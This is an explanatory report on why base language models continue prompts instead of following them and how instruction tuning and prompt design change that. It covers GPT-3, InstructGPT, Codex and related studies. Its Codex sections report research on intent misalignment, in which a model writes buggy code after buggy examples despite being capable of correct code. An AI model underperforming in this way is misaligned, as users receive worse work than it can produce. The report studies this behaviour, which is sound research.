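# From text continuation to task execution in base and instruction-tuned language models

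## Why a base model extends an instruction

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents, most of them web pages. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with no further training is called a base model. When a person types an instruction into a base model, the model often extends the prompt (the text the person typed) as a document instead of following the instruction. It may produce another instruction, the rest of a list, or a forum reply. Such output is called a continuation. Instruction tuning is further training on instructions paired with good responses, after which the model usually answers the same prompt.

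Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and then Italy, while a tuned model answers Paris. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, use a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a model may extend with a request for a cake recipe. The training objective explains most of this behavior. Ignorance is an unlikely cause, since recipes and capitals are common on the web.

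### Next-token prediction

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability gives

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The probability of the whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A language model supplies each factor: at every position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to lower the negative log-likelihood of real documents, as Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, set out for the models of that period:

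$$L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

A position adds about 0.69 to the loss if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, about 4.6 if it gave 0.01, and nothing if it gave 1. Over many documents, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If a passage appears many times in the corpus, followed by another question nine times in ten and by an answer once in ten, the best prediction gives the question a probability of 0.9 and the answer 0.1.

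No term in this formula refers to a user. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, calls the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

To produce text, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. It stops when it picks a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A base model may produce a lot of text before that token. Lambert shows what Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, produced after "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output correctly began with George W. Bush, then continued through Jeb Bush, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training (the stages that follow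 pretraining), also named Bush, but it then gave his dates in office and stopped.

### The documents in which instructions appear

An imperative sentence on the web is weak evidence that the next words will carry it out. On some pages, a story follows "Write a story about a frog." In a school worksheet, blank lines and exercise 2 may come next. In a list of writing prompts, the next line may be "Write a story about a lighthouse." In a forum thread, the next text may be a reply, such as a complaint about homework.

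*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of what such a corpus contains. It sorts 200 billion tokens of cleaned text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, into 24 formats. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, comment sections and discussion forums 8.3%, tutorials 3.6% and creative writing 1.9%. Q&A forums and FAQ pages, the two formats that by definition pair a question with an answer, together made up 1.2%. A small classifier trained to imitate a larger model assigned the labels, and the scheme has no category for worksheets or lists of writing prompts. AI companies mix their own training data, so these figures don't show what any particular commercial model was trained on.

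These are shares of the whole corpus. A reader who has seen the prompt can narrow the field, and so can a model. Write x for the prompt, y for the text that follows and d for a type of document. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d)$$

The first factor is the weight on each document type, given the prompt. The second is the probability of the output in a document of that type. For a collection of documents, the equation is just the law of total probability, which holds however one divides the documents into types. When applied to a model, the equation describes behavior but does not specify the mechanism behind it. *R²A* (2026), which splits a model's output in a similar way, also notes that the formula does not require separate modules for the two factors.

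By Bayes' rule, the weight P(d|x) is proportional to P(x|d)P(d), which is how often documents of type d contain the prompt times how common the type is. Keskar and colleagues put a code naming the source in front of every training text, so they could observe both directions of this relation. Given "A knife", their model continued with a scream and a spider under the code for a horror forum, and with praise of the knife and a rating of 4.0 under the code for product reviews. They also calculated which source best fitted a given sentence, treating all sources as equally common beforehand. For a sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent, the top source was a legal advice forum. For "Global warming is a lie." it was a forum for unpopular opinions, but without the full stop it was a forum for simple explanations. If one punctuation mark can change the ranking, the exact wording of an instruction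 should affect a base model's output a good deal. An ordinary base model has no source codes, though, and has to infer the type from the text alone.

### A worked example

This table uses invented numbers to compare the chance that a story follows the prompt "Write a story about a frog" under two sets of weights.

| Document type | Chance of a story in this type | Weight before | Contribution before | Weight after | Contribution after |
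|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.0080 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| List of writing prompts | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.0035 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Forum thread | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| Prompt with a response below it | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.0450 | 0.95 | 0.8550 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 0.0765 | 1.00 | 0.8575 |

The change raises the share of attempts that produce a story from about one in thirteen to six in seven. The second column stays the same, and so does the quality of the stories, because the model draws them from the same distribution once the document type is fixed. Any particular frog story that occurs only in the last document type becomes nineteen times as likely (0.95 divided by 0.05).

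The example is a clean case of elicitation, which means bringing out an ability the model already has rather than teaching a new one. Real training can change both factors, shifting the weights and also altering what the model writes within a type, for better or worse. Some evidence suggests that much of the second factor is in place before tuning. Hewitt and colleagues found that two base models ranked the right response to an instruction above a response to some other instruction about as often as their tuned versions did. But the right response can rank above that alternative and still rank below a third string, such as the next exercise on a worksheet.

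### Moving the weights

The easiest way to make a useful document type more probable is to change the prompt. A user of a base model can replace the instruction with the opening of the document they want, such as a title and "Once upon a time a frog". Researchers call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples of the task, and few-shot when it contains a few. A few-shot prompt for the frog story would put two or three other instructions, each followed by its story, before the frog instruction.

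Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a theory of why worked examples help. When GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, is given their prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", it puts the most probability on "Polish". In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as the pattern of a short biography in this example, and a model must infer that concept to predict the text well. The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, written as an integral with the same form as the sum over document types. Each further example multiplies a rival concept's weight, relative to the correct one, by roughly the ratio of the example's likelihoods under the two concepts. If every example is half as likely under the rival, ten examples cut its relative weight about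 a thousandfold.

Few-shot prompts join examples in ways that ordinary documents do not. After giving someone's nationality as German, a biography moves on to their occupation, not to Gandhi. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds if the information in each example outweighs the error from these unnatural joins. The proof assumes that a simple statistical process, a hidden Markov model, generated every document, that the right concept is among those in the training data, and that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. Small networks trained on artificial data of this kind behaved as predicted, and they lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt when the experimenters removed the hidden concepts from the data. These results support the mechanism in a toy setting, but the experiments do not test whether GPT-3 works this way.

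Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model itself. Developers collect k instructions x, each with an example response y, and train the model to reproduce the responses:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Like the pretraining loss, this loss is a sum of negative log-probabilities of next tokens, but its inner sum covers only the tokens of the response. The pretraining loss on the same pair would also include −log p(x), the term for predicting the instruction, which developers normally mask out. Hewitt and colleagues cite work by Shi and others in which training on instruction and response together did better than training on the response alone, so the mask is probably not what turns a base model into an assistant. The decisive difference is in the data. In the tuning example, the token right after "Write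 a story about a frog" is "Once". Lowering the loss raises the probability of "Once" and, because the probabilities at each position sum to 1, takes probability away from alternatives such as "Write", the first word of the next item in a list.

The adjustment is small compared with pretraining. Lambert says the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is usually 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model, it is 0.00001 rather than 0.0003. In an exercise that accompanies his book, readers fine-tune a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model on instructions and responses written by people. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred steps, it gives short answers to the same prompts and then stops.

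Both SFT and later use of the model depend on a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where the user's text and the model's reply begin and end. The software wraps the user's message in markers for the user's turn, then adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the next token has to be the first token of a reply. In the mixture view, the template is an extremely informative part of the prompt because a response always follows it in the tuning data and worksheets never contain it. The labels don't need to mean anything in English. Hewitt and colleagues replaced "user" and "assistant" with "A" and "B" and reached the same conclusions. After SFT, many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model toward outputs that people prefer.

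A newer account replaces the mixture view's document types with speakers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a statistical reason for modeling characters: a person's traits, values and style persist from text to text, so inferring them makes that person's next words easier to predict. It hypothesizes that models learn to make this inference. This account is compatible with the mixture view, since a worksheet and a helpful expert's answer differ in both format and author.

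### Three outcomes

Suppose a parent types "Write a story about a frog for my daughter, she is four and it is bedtime". The model may output "Write a story about a duck for my son, he is six", which continues the text as part of a document instead of responding to it as a request. Or it may output a long and well-made story in which a heron eats the frog. This follows the literal reading, because it is a story about a frog. A short, calm story that ends with the frog asleep follows the intended reading, which is what the parent wanted done. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* makes a related distinction between explicit intentions, such as following instructions, and implicit ones, such as staying truthful.

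The heron story and the sleeping frog sit in the same row of the table. Both are responses below a prompt, so a shift of weight to that row cannot choose between them. The choice depends on a second set of weights, over readings r of the request:

$$P(y \mid x, d) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x, d)\, P(y \mid x, d, r)$$

Tuning could completely repair the first set of weights and leave the second unchanged, or it could change both. An experiment that only counts how often a model answers will not distinguish these possibilities.

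A single output can mislead in other ways too. A clumsy bedtime story may come from a model that responds to the right request but lacks the ability to write well. And a base model can give a correct answer just by continuing a document. When Keskar and colleagues prompted CTRL with the code for question answering and a question about the capital of India, it output "New Delhi", then wrote and answered two more questions.

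## GPT-3 given plain instructions

OpenAI published several examples of GPT-3's responses to ordinary requests. The best known is in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that announced InstructGPT. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 output four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT output one sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, attributed the difference to GPT-3 guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random webpage.

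*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gives further examples from the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters). One prompt asked, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story requests in French, about a child who ends up in a story of the gods, a young man who has an adventure in a distant age, and a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. None mentions the frog, but their themes are similar to the original's, so the output would fit well in a list of related writing prompts.

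Another prompt showed a short Python function that computes binomial coefficients and asked what the list C in it was for. GPT-3 listed four options labeled A to D, such as "to store the value of C[0]", as exam questions often do, but chose none. InstructGPT explained that the list holds values of the coefficient as the function runs, which the researchers judged not quite correct.

GPT-3 sometimes responded to an instruction instead of continuing the document, but its response could be false. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it wrote that the cannonball would bounce off because pumpkins are strong magnets.

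### How often GPT-3 continued a request

The researchers cherry-picked the prompts in these comparisons to illustrate certain behaviors, but they did not cherry-pick the outputs. They also report that GPT-3 answered the question about the list C about 50% of the time. Continuation is therefore a rate, which depends on the prompt. Write c(x) for the chance that a model continues prompt x instead of responding to it. For the code question, c(x) was about 0.5. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives an answer is

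$$1 - c(x)^k$$

which is about 94% for four attempts. A patient user could usually get an answer out of GPT-3 by asking again, although it might be a wrong one.

GPT-3's overall rate would be the average of c(x) over the requests people make. Hand-picked prompts cannot give that average, since someone looking for good illustrations will favor prompts with a high c(x). The researchers did not track these behaviors quantitatively, but they write that GPT-3 rarely follows instructions about code or in languages other than English. "Rarely" is hard to reconcile with following instructions one time in two, unless the code question was easier than most.

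### The Turking Test

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) was an early attempt to measure instruction following over many prompts. The name refers to "turkers", people who do small paid tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Efrat and Levy applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 but had not received it when they published, so they tested GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI base model with 1.5 billion parameters.

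Three of the tasks came from instructions that Mechanical Turk workers had followed to build well-known datasets. For SNLI, the model had to read a photo caption and write one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For SQuAD, it had to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and for NewsQA, questions about the highlights of a news story. The other tasks were much simpler, such as listing the nouns in a sentence or copying out its fourth word.

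The scoring was lenient. An output passed if it began with a valid answer, with or without an introductory phrase. Text after the answer didn't count against it, because GPT-2 rarely produced the token that ends a text. Efrat and Levy reworded each instruction to get the best results they could, and they reported results from the better of two methods of picking tokens.

| Task | Correct outputs | Score for one fixed answer |
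|---|---|---|
| Three sentences about a photo (SNLI) | 0.4% | |
| Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 0.2% | |
| Questions about news highlights (NewsQA) | 4.2% | |
| List all the nouns | 9.0% | |
| List the nouns that meet a condition | 3.5% | |
| Write the nth word | 2.0% | 6.4% (always "the") |
| Write the nth character | 1.3% | 13.8% (always "e") |

Efrat and Levy then examined 150 outputs from each dataset task. GPT-2 continued the supplied text, for example by adding more news highlights, in 24% of NewsQA outputs and 17% of SNLI outputs. It wrote more instructions in 19% of SNLI outputs. On the simplest tasks it often repeated the sentence or the whole prompt, in 46% of outputs when asked to find the nth word and 59% when asked to find the nth character.

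Continuation explains only part of the failure. In 38% of SQuAD outputs, GPT-2 wrote questions, but they were either unrelated to the paragraph or so general that they would fit any paragraph. The NewsQA instructions banned "why" questions and some "how" questions, but 49% of outputs contained at least one banned question, so in those outputs the model had at least begun the task.

These scores are a poor guide to GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. They also don't show whether GPT-2 lacked the skill or mistook the prompt for the wrong kind of document, because it hardly ever succeeded under any wording. Document type does seem to have mattered, however. The original turkers filled in boxes on web forms, and Efrat and Levy replaced these visual cues with lines of text such as "Write questions about them:". Without those lines, GPT-2 scored 0% on all three dataset tasks.

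### Prompts that make the answer come next

People who used GPT-3 learned not to give it plain instructions. When OpenAI wanted instructions to train the first InstructGPT models, it had to ask contractors to write them, because customers seldom sent such prompts to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes invented prompts that resemble what customers did send. To ask a question, a user might type "Q:" and the question, then "A:" on a new line. To get baby names, a user might start a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and leave the number 3 blank. A request to rephrase a sentence could end with "Alternate phrasing:" and an opening quotation mark, so that the next token would belong to the new sentence.

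One of these prompts presents a summarization task as a short story. An InstructGPT customer could write "Summarize this for a second-grade student:" and paste in a text. The GPT-3 version begins "My second grader asked me what this passage means." It then gives the passage and a line in which the parent reports having rephrased it in plain terms. Almost any sensible continuation after that line is a summary for a child.

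Reynolds and McDonell (2021) explain the reasoning behind such prompts in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. Since GPT-3 may continue a text in any way that fits some plausible context, a prompt should be consistent with the output the user wants and inconsistent with everything else. Their example is "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure was another French sentence, since nothing in the prompt shows that the French passage is over. Adding a line break after the sentence or putting it in quotation marks makes a translation more likely. A layout with "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next is even more reliable.

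They tested this layout on a standard set of French-to-English translations. Below are the BLEU scores for Curie, a GPT-3 model they inferred to have 13 billion parameters. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and rises with the overlap between an output and a human translation.

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original format | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:" | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
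| A sentence about a masterful translator | 32.9 | | |

With no examples, the two labels produced better translations than OpenAI's format with ten. Adding one example to the labeled layout made the results worse. According to Reynolds and McDonell, the model treated the example as an earlier part of the same narrative, and some of its content appeared in the translation. They conclude that examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 locate a task it learned in pretraining rather than teach it the task, and that a good description can do the same.

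The evidence for this covers only one task, because of budget and time limits, and includes no scores from the 175-billion-parameter model. On Babbage, a smaller model, the labels alone scored 23.5, slightly below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format reached with ten examples. On Curie, the rerun of OpenAI's format also scored below the published result of 22.4 with no examples.

Still, the way the model failed supports the idea. With OpenAI's prompt and no examples, the model often did not attempt a translation. It wrote more French, or blanks and underscores for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell did not count these cases, but they recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without them. As a rough estimate, if BLEU were a simple average and an output with no translation scored zero, the whole gap between 33.3 and 18.7 would appear if 44% of outputs contained no translation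 and the rest were as good as before.

### An assistant written as a transcript

These layouts each serve one task. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wanted a single prompt that would work for any request. They used Anthropic's own base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. Their 4,600-word prompt consisted of 14 fictional conversations between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any tests. A user's message was added to the end of these conversations, so the most likely next text was the assistant's reply.

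The model still did not stop on its own after a reply. It continued by writing the label that introduces the human's next line, and the software treated that label as the signal to stop.

The prompt's effect depended on model size. It lowered small models' scores on two sets of programming problems but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. The larger models also often avoided harmful behavior, even though no conversation in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a request. A shorter prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse when contractors compared the replies. The contractors never compared prompted models with unprompted ones, because the researchers expected an unprompted model to drop the dialogue format. Their comparisons therefore do not show how much the prompt improved on a bare request.

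Askell and colleagues also trained the effect of the prompt into the model, a method they call context distillation. Write C for the prompt, X for text from a large corpus, p₀ for the original model and p_θ for the model in training. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Training therefore pushes the new model's predictions without the prompt toward the original model's predictions with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 14 conversations would instead make such conversations more probable as documents. The paper's example is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt gives 64 a high probability as the next number, but fine-tuning a model on the list does not make it likely to start a new text with 64.

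The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many but not all of the tests, and contractors preferred the prompted one only about 53% of the time. The training targets came entirely from the base model's predictions under the prompt, so training can put at least this much of an assistant's behavior into the parameters without further examples of good responses.

OpenAI's researchers also needed a general prompt, so that they could compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 at its best. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a contest between two of them to find the best prefix, which is text placed before the user's instruction. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes. The winner was the prefix that gave GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model, a model trained to predict which outputs the project's human raters would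 prefer. With this prefix, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons, compared with 85% without it.

### What a working prompt proves

A prompt changes a model's input but not its parameters. If GPT-3 translates a French sentence under one layout and continues it in French under another, the knowledge needed for the translation was in the parameters both times. This inference is strongest when the prompt contains little information about the answer. The labels "French:" and "English:" supply no French vocabulary. A prompt of fourteen conversations contains much more information, including the tone and typical length of a good reply, so some of the credit for the resulting assistant belongs to the people who wrote them. A person who tries many prompts or keeps the best of several outputs also deserves some of the credit, because they supply judgment that the model has not shown.

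Failure under a prompt is much weaker evidence, since another prompt might have worked. The 71% figure compares tuning with the best prefix from a modest search, a contest that produced four prefixes in two hours of work. Nobody knows how close the winning prefix came to the best possible one.

OpenAI said that tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach through prompts alone. It argued that tuning had little capacity to teach new abilities because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. GPT-3 is therefore unlikely to have learned French or Python during tuning. It could still have learned conventions, such as how long an answer should be, because a model may need few examples to learn them.

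Successful prompts are even weaker evidence of whether GPT-3 could work out what a user wanted. The parent with the second grader has already decided that the passage needs a plain paraphrase and has written a document that only a paraphrase would fit. In the notation of the previous section, such a prompt fixes both the document type d and the reading r, so a good result shows that the model can write the text once both are settled. Reynolds and McDonell describe a request that left the reading open. Asked to explain things simply and "point out if I'm wrong", the model might produce a comic dialogue in which the user is always wrong and the other speaker grows increasingly exasperated. Their remedy was to write the scene as a conversation between a teacher and a student.

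## Codex and the first measured definition of misalignment

Codex is a family of language models that OpenAI trained to write Python. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 GB of public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share software. The objective was still next-token prediction, so Codex had no more training as an assistant than GPT-3 did. A separate production version powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a programmer types.

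To test the models, the researchers wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Each prompt contains the first line of a Python function and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do. The model writes the rest of the function, and software runs it against tests. With one attempt per problem, the largest Codex model solved 28.8%. GPT models without the extra training on code solved almost none.

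Codex continued documents much as GPT-3 did. After finishing a function, it kept writing more, so the software had to stop the output at markers such as the start of a new function. A related model that wrote docstrings for finished code produced "I just found this function online", a remark that would fit some code on GitHub.

Unlike a bare request for a story about a frog, a HumanEval prompt already favors the right type of document, because on GitHub a docstring is usually followed by the function it describes. But the code on GitHub may not work, and a model that imitates it will imitate the mistakes too.

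### Trying to do what the user wants

Alignment researchers already had a way to separate a lack of ability from other causes of unhelpful behavior. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the store for apples because it believes the person likes them, but the person prefers oranges. The AI is mistaken but still aligned, because the term covers only motives. More knowledge would make it more useful but not more aligned. Researchers now call this property intent alignment.

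In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) divide the problem of getting an AI to behave as a person wants into two parts. The AI has to intend to behave that way, which is intent alignment, and it has to be competent enough to succeed. If it has that intent, any remaining errors would be accidents. But they also write that nobody knows how to express "trying" mathematically, and that it is unclear whether current systems have intentions at all. Asking a system what it is trying to do would not resolve this, since its answer might be untrustworthy.

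According to Christiano, a system's training objective does not reveal its motives. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not aim to maximize it. By the same reasoning, training a model on next-token prediction does not prove that the model aims to predict tokens.

The gap between ability and behavior also matters outside code, for example in health advice. GPT-3's training data included a huge amount of text about illness, so the model might be able to give better advice than strangers on a forum. But it can still answer a plain question about symptoms the way a stranger would, and a user who knows little about medicine cannot easily tell whether a better answer was available. One proposal for studying the problem is to have experts tune a model until it performs well. Researchers then look for a way for non-experts to get the same performance from the model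 without the experts' help.

### The definition

Chen and colleagues wanted a version of intent alignment that an experiment could test. Under their definition, a model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and both of these conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of outputting A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

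If a model produces bad code because it cannot write good code, it is incompetent and the definition does not apply. The conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary, so a model that fails to meet them could still be misaligned.

"Capable" includes abilities that the model does not normally display. Either of these would show that a model is capable of a task X:

- People can get the model to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that draws on latent abilities instead of adding new ones.
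- Some other task Y requires X, and the model is capable of Y.

The definition depends on what the same model can do under other conditions, rather than on its motives. Chen and colleagues do write that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help. They infer this from its training objective, which is the inference Christiano warned against. But they call it only an intuitive notion, and a model with no motives could meet both of the definition's conditions.

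Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the paper, restated the definition in a 2021 post that encouraged other researchers to measure misalignment in existing models. A commenter pointed out a problem with A and B. If they are exact outputs, the model must be capable of producing one particular program. If they are properties, such as "working" and "buggy", the user prefers A only when all else is equal, and may also care whether the code is short, clear or elegant. Failing to produce one preferred property therefore does not prove misalignment. A reply suggested letting A be the best answer in the user's view and B any worse answer, but added that narrower categories are easier to analyze.

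The same commenter objected to the test that relies on a second task, arguing that someone who sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot know that it has to do X to do Y, because it may have found another way to do Y. The reply conceded that the test needs assumptions about the model's internal workings.

The largest Codex model solved 70.2% of HumanEval problems at least once in 100 attempts. It could produce those solutions, but the tests picked them out, which raises the question of whether it should count as capable of solving the problems. Codex-S, a version with further training on correct functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 44.5% when the researchers drew 100 attempts and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. That selection used no tests, so the model's probabilities contained some information about which code worked.

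### The buggy-code experiment

Chen and colleagues predicted that Codex would follow confused code with more confused code, even when it could do better. To test this, they took the first 30 HumanEval problems in alphabetical order of function name and wrote one subtly wrong solution for each. They then ran Codex on 158 problems (HumanEval has 164, according to the main text) under three conditions: the problem came after three others with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, or alone. They drew the examples at random from the 30, excluding the problem under test. Some prompts also included the comment "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs" just before the final docstring. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to a low 0.2.

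The bugs resemble ordinary slips. One function in a sample prompt should list the planets whose orbits lie between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune, but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury because it assumes the first planet is closer to the Sun. Another should sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but it uses the variable "s" instead of "i", so it sorts the letters of the whole sentence once for every word.

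Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. With no examples, Codex still did significantly worse than it could.

The mixture view from the first section of this report accounts for all these results if the hidden variable is the quality of the author. Write a for the type of author:

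$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid x)\, P(\text{correct} \mid x, a)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all authors are careful and write correct functions 75% of the time, while the other half are careless and do so 25% of the time. A buggy function is then three times as likely to come from a careless author as from a careful one. Three buggy functions make the odds 27 to 1 that the author is careless, and three correct functions make them 27 to 1 that the author is careful. A model that imitates the inferred author would write correct code about 73% of the time after correct examples, 50% with no examples and 27% after buggy ones. A model too weak to infer anything about the author would score 50% in all three cases. This would explain why larger models showed a larger gap, although the experiment did not include a check of Codex's internals for such an inference.

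The gap may grow with model size partly because larger models solve more problems and so have more successes to lose. In the main HumanEval results, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of problems and the one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of its successes, the gap would be 3.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 7.2 for the larger one, even though both were equally sensitive to bugs. The share of successes lost would be a better measure of whether misalignment itself gets worse with scale.

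### Does Codex meet the conditions?

The evidence for the first condition is good. Solutions to three unrelated problems contain almost no information about how to solve a fourth, yet Codex did better when those solutions were correct. Barnes proposes that a prompt reveals misalignment if it improves the model's output without giving information that would help a human do the task better. The correct solutions meet this test, since a competent programmer would hardly need them to write a working function.

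For the second condition, Chen and colleagues assume that Codex could easily learn, through fine-tuning, to detect the comment asking for correct code. From this they infer that it can distinguish users who want correct code from users who want buggy code. They report no such fine-tuning. The assumption is plausible for one fixed comment, since even a simple program could search for the sentence. But recognizing what a user wants is much harder than finding a sentence, because people express what they want in many ways or leave it unsaid.

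A proper test would need one set of prompts where users want working code and another where they want broken code, perhaps for a debugging exercise. Researchers would tune the model on some of the prompts to tell the two sets apart, then test it on wordings it had not seen. The number of tuning examples would also matter, because the definition allows any amount of data far smaller than pretraining used, and Codex's training on code alone covered 100 billion tokens. A model could learn a new distinction from a few thousand examples and still count as having been capable of it all along. A commenter on Barnes's post noted that single cases can also mislead, since a classifier that guesses at random will get some right, and a researcher could pick those as examples where the model seems to understand.

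The main objection that Chen and colleagues discuss is that the buggy prompts may confuse Codex. If they differ enough from the training data, the model may lose the ability to write good code after them, and the first condition would not be met. Chen and colleagues reply that GitHub is full of poor code and that they chose common kinds of bug, in code that compiles and often runs without errors.

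This reply is mostly convincing. A file with three unrelated exercises in a row may be unusual, but the prompts with correct examples had the same layout, so it cannot explain the gap. However, some of the bugs may have been less subtle than the description suggests. As printed in the appendix, a buggy function for listing prime numbers ends in a line that Python would reject. A stronger control would use correct but strange examples, with odd variable names or roundabout methods, and the model should assign them as low a probability as the buggy ones. If they hurt performance as much, confusion would be the better explanation.

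The comment had little effect, which is consistent with how GPT-3 responded to plain instructions. Codex's training did not mark comments as user requests, so the comment was just another line in the file. The three functions above it were still evidence that the author was careless.

### Later studies of buggy code

In the Codex prompts, the bugs were in separate functions that the model could ignore. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested bugs in the function that the model had to finish. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues took correct HumanEval solutions, reversed one operator in each, such as changing a plus to a minus, and cut the solution off somewhere after the change. They gave the resulting 1,896 prompts to two families of code models, CodeGen and InCoder. The table shows the percentage of completions that passed all tests.

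| Model | Correct beginning | Buggy beginning | No beginning | Suspect line rewritten first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 14.1 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 24.9 |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 9.1 |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 16.4 |

The fall from 54.9% to 3.1% overstates the failure in the Codex sense, because a correct beginning contains part of the answer and a buggy one may leave no natural way to finish the function correctly. A fairer comparison is with the model's score when it is given no beginning. The larger CodeGen model solved 9.3% of the problems from scratch, so it would have solved three times as many if it had discarded the buggy beginnings.

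The gap between no beginning and a buggy one also grew with model size here, from 4.0 to 6.2 points for CodeGen and from 3.4 to 5.9 points for InCoder. But the share of successes lost fell from 85% to 67% for CodeGen and stayed at about 86% for InCoder. This shows that the gap can widen without models becoming more sensitive to bugs, though it does not overturn the Codex result, since it comes from only two sizes per family and a different task.

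The last column bears on what code models can detect. Dinh and colleagues scored each line by how far the probability of its actual tokens fell below that of the most likely ones. The larger InCoder model then rewrote the highest-scoring line before the completion began. The larger CodeGen model's pass rate rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. Barnes had suggested in her post that if a model's probabilities reliably identified buggy lines, researchers should conclude that the model often "knows" about the bugs. The method worked less well on mistakes from real programming contests, where the same model's pass rate rose only from 4.3% to 7.2%.

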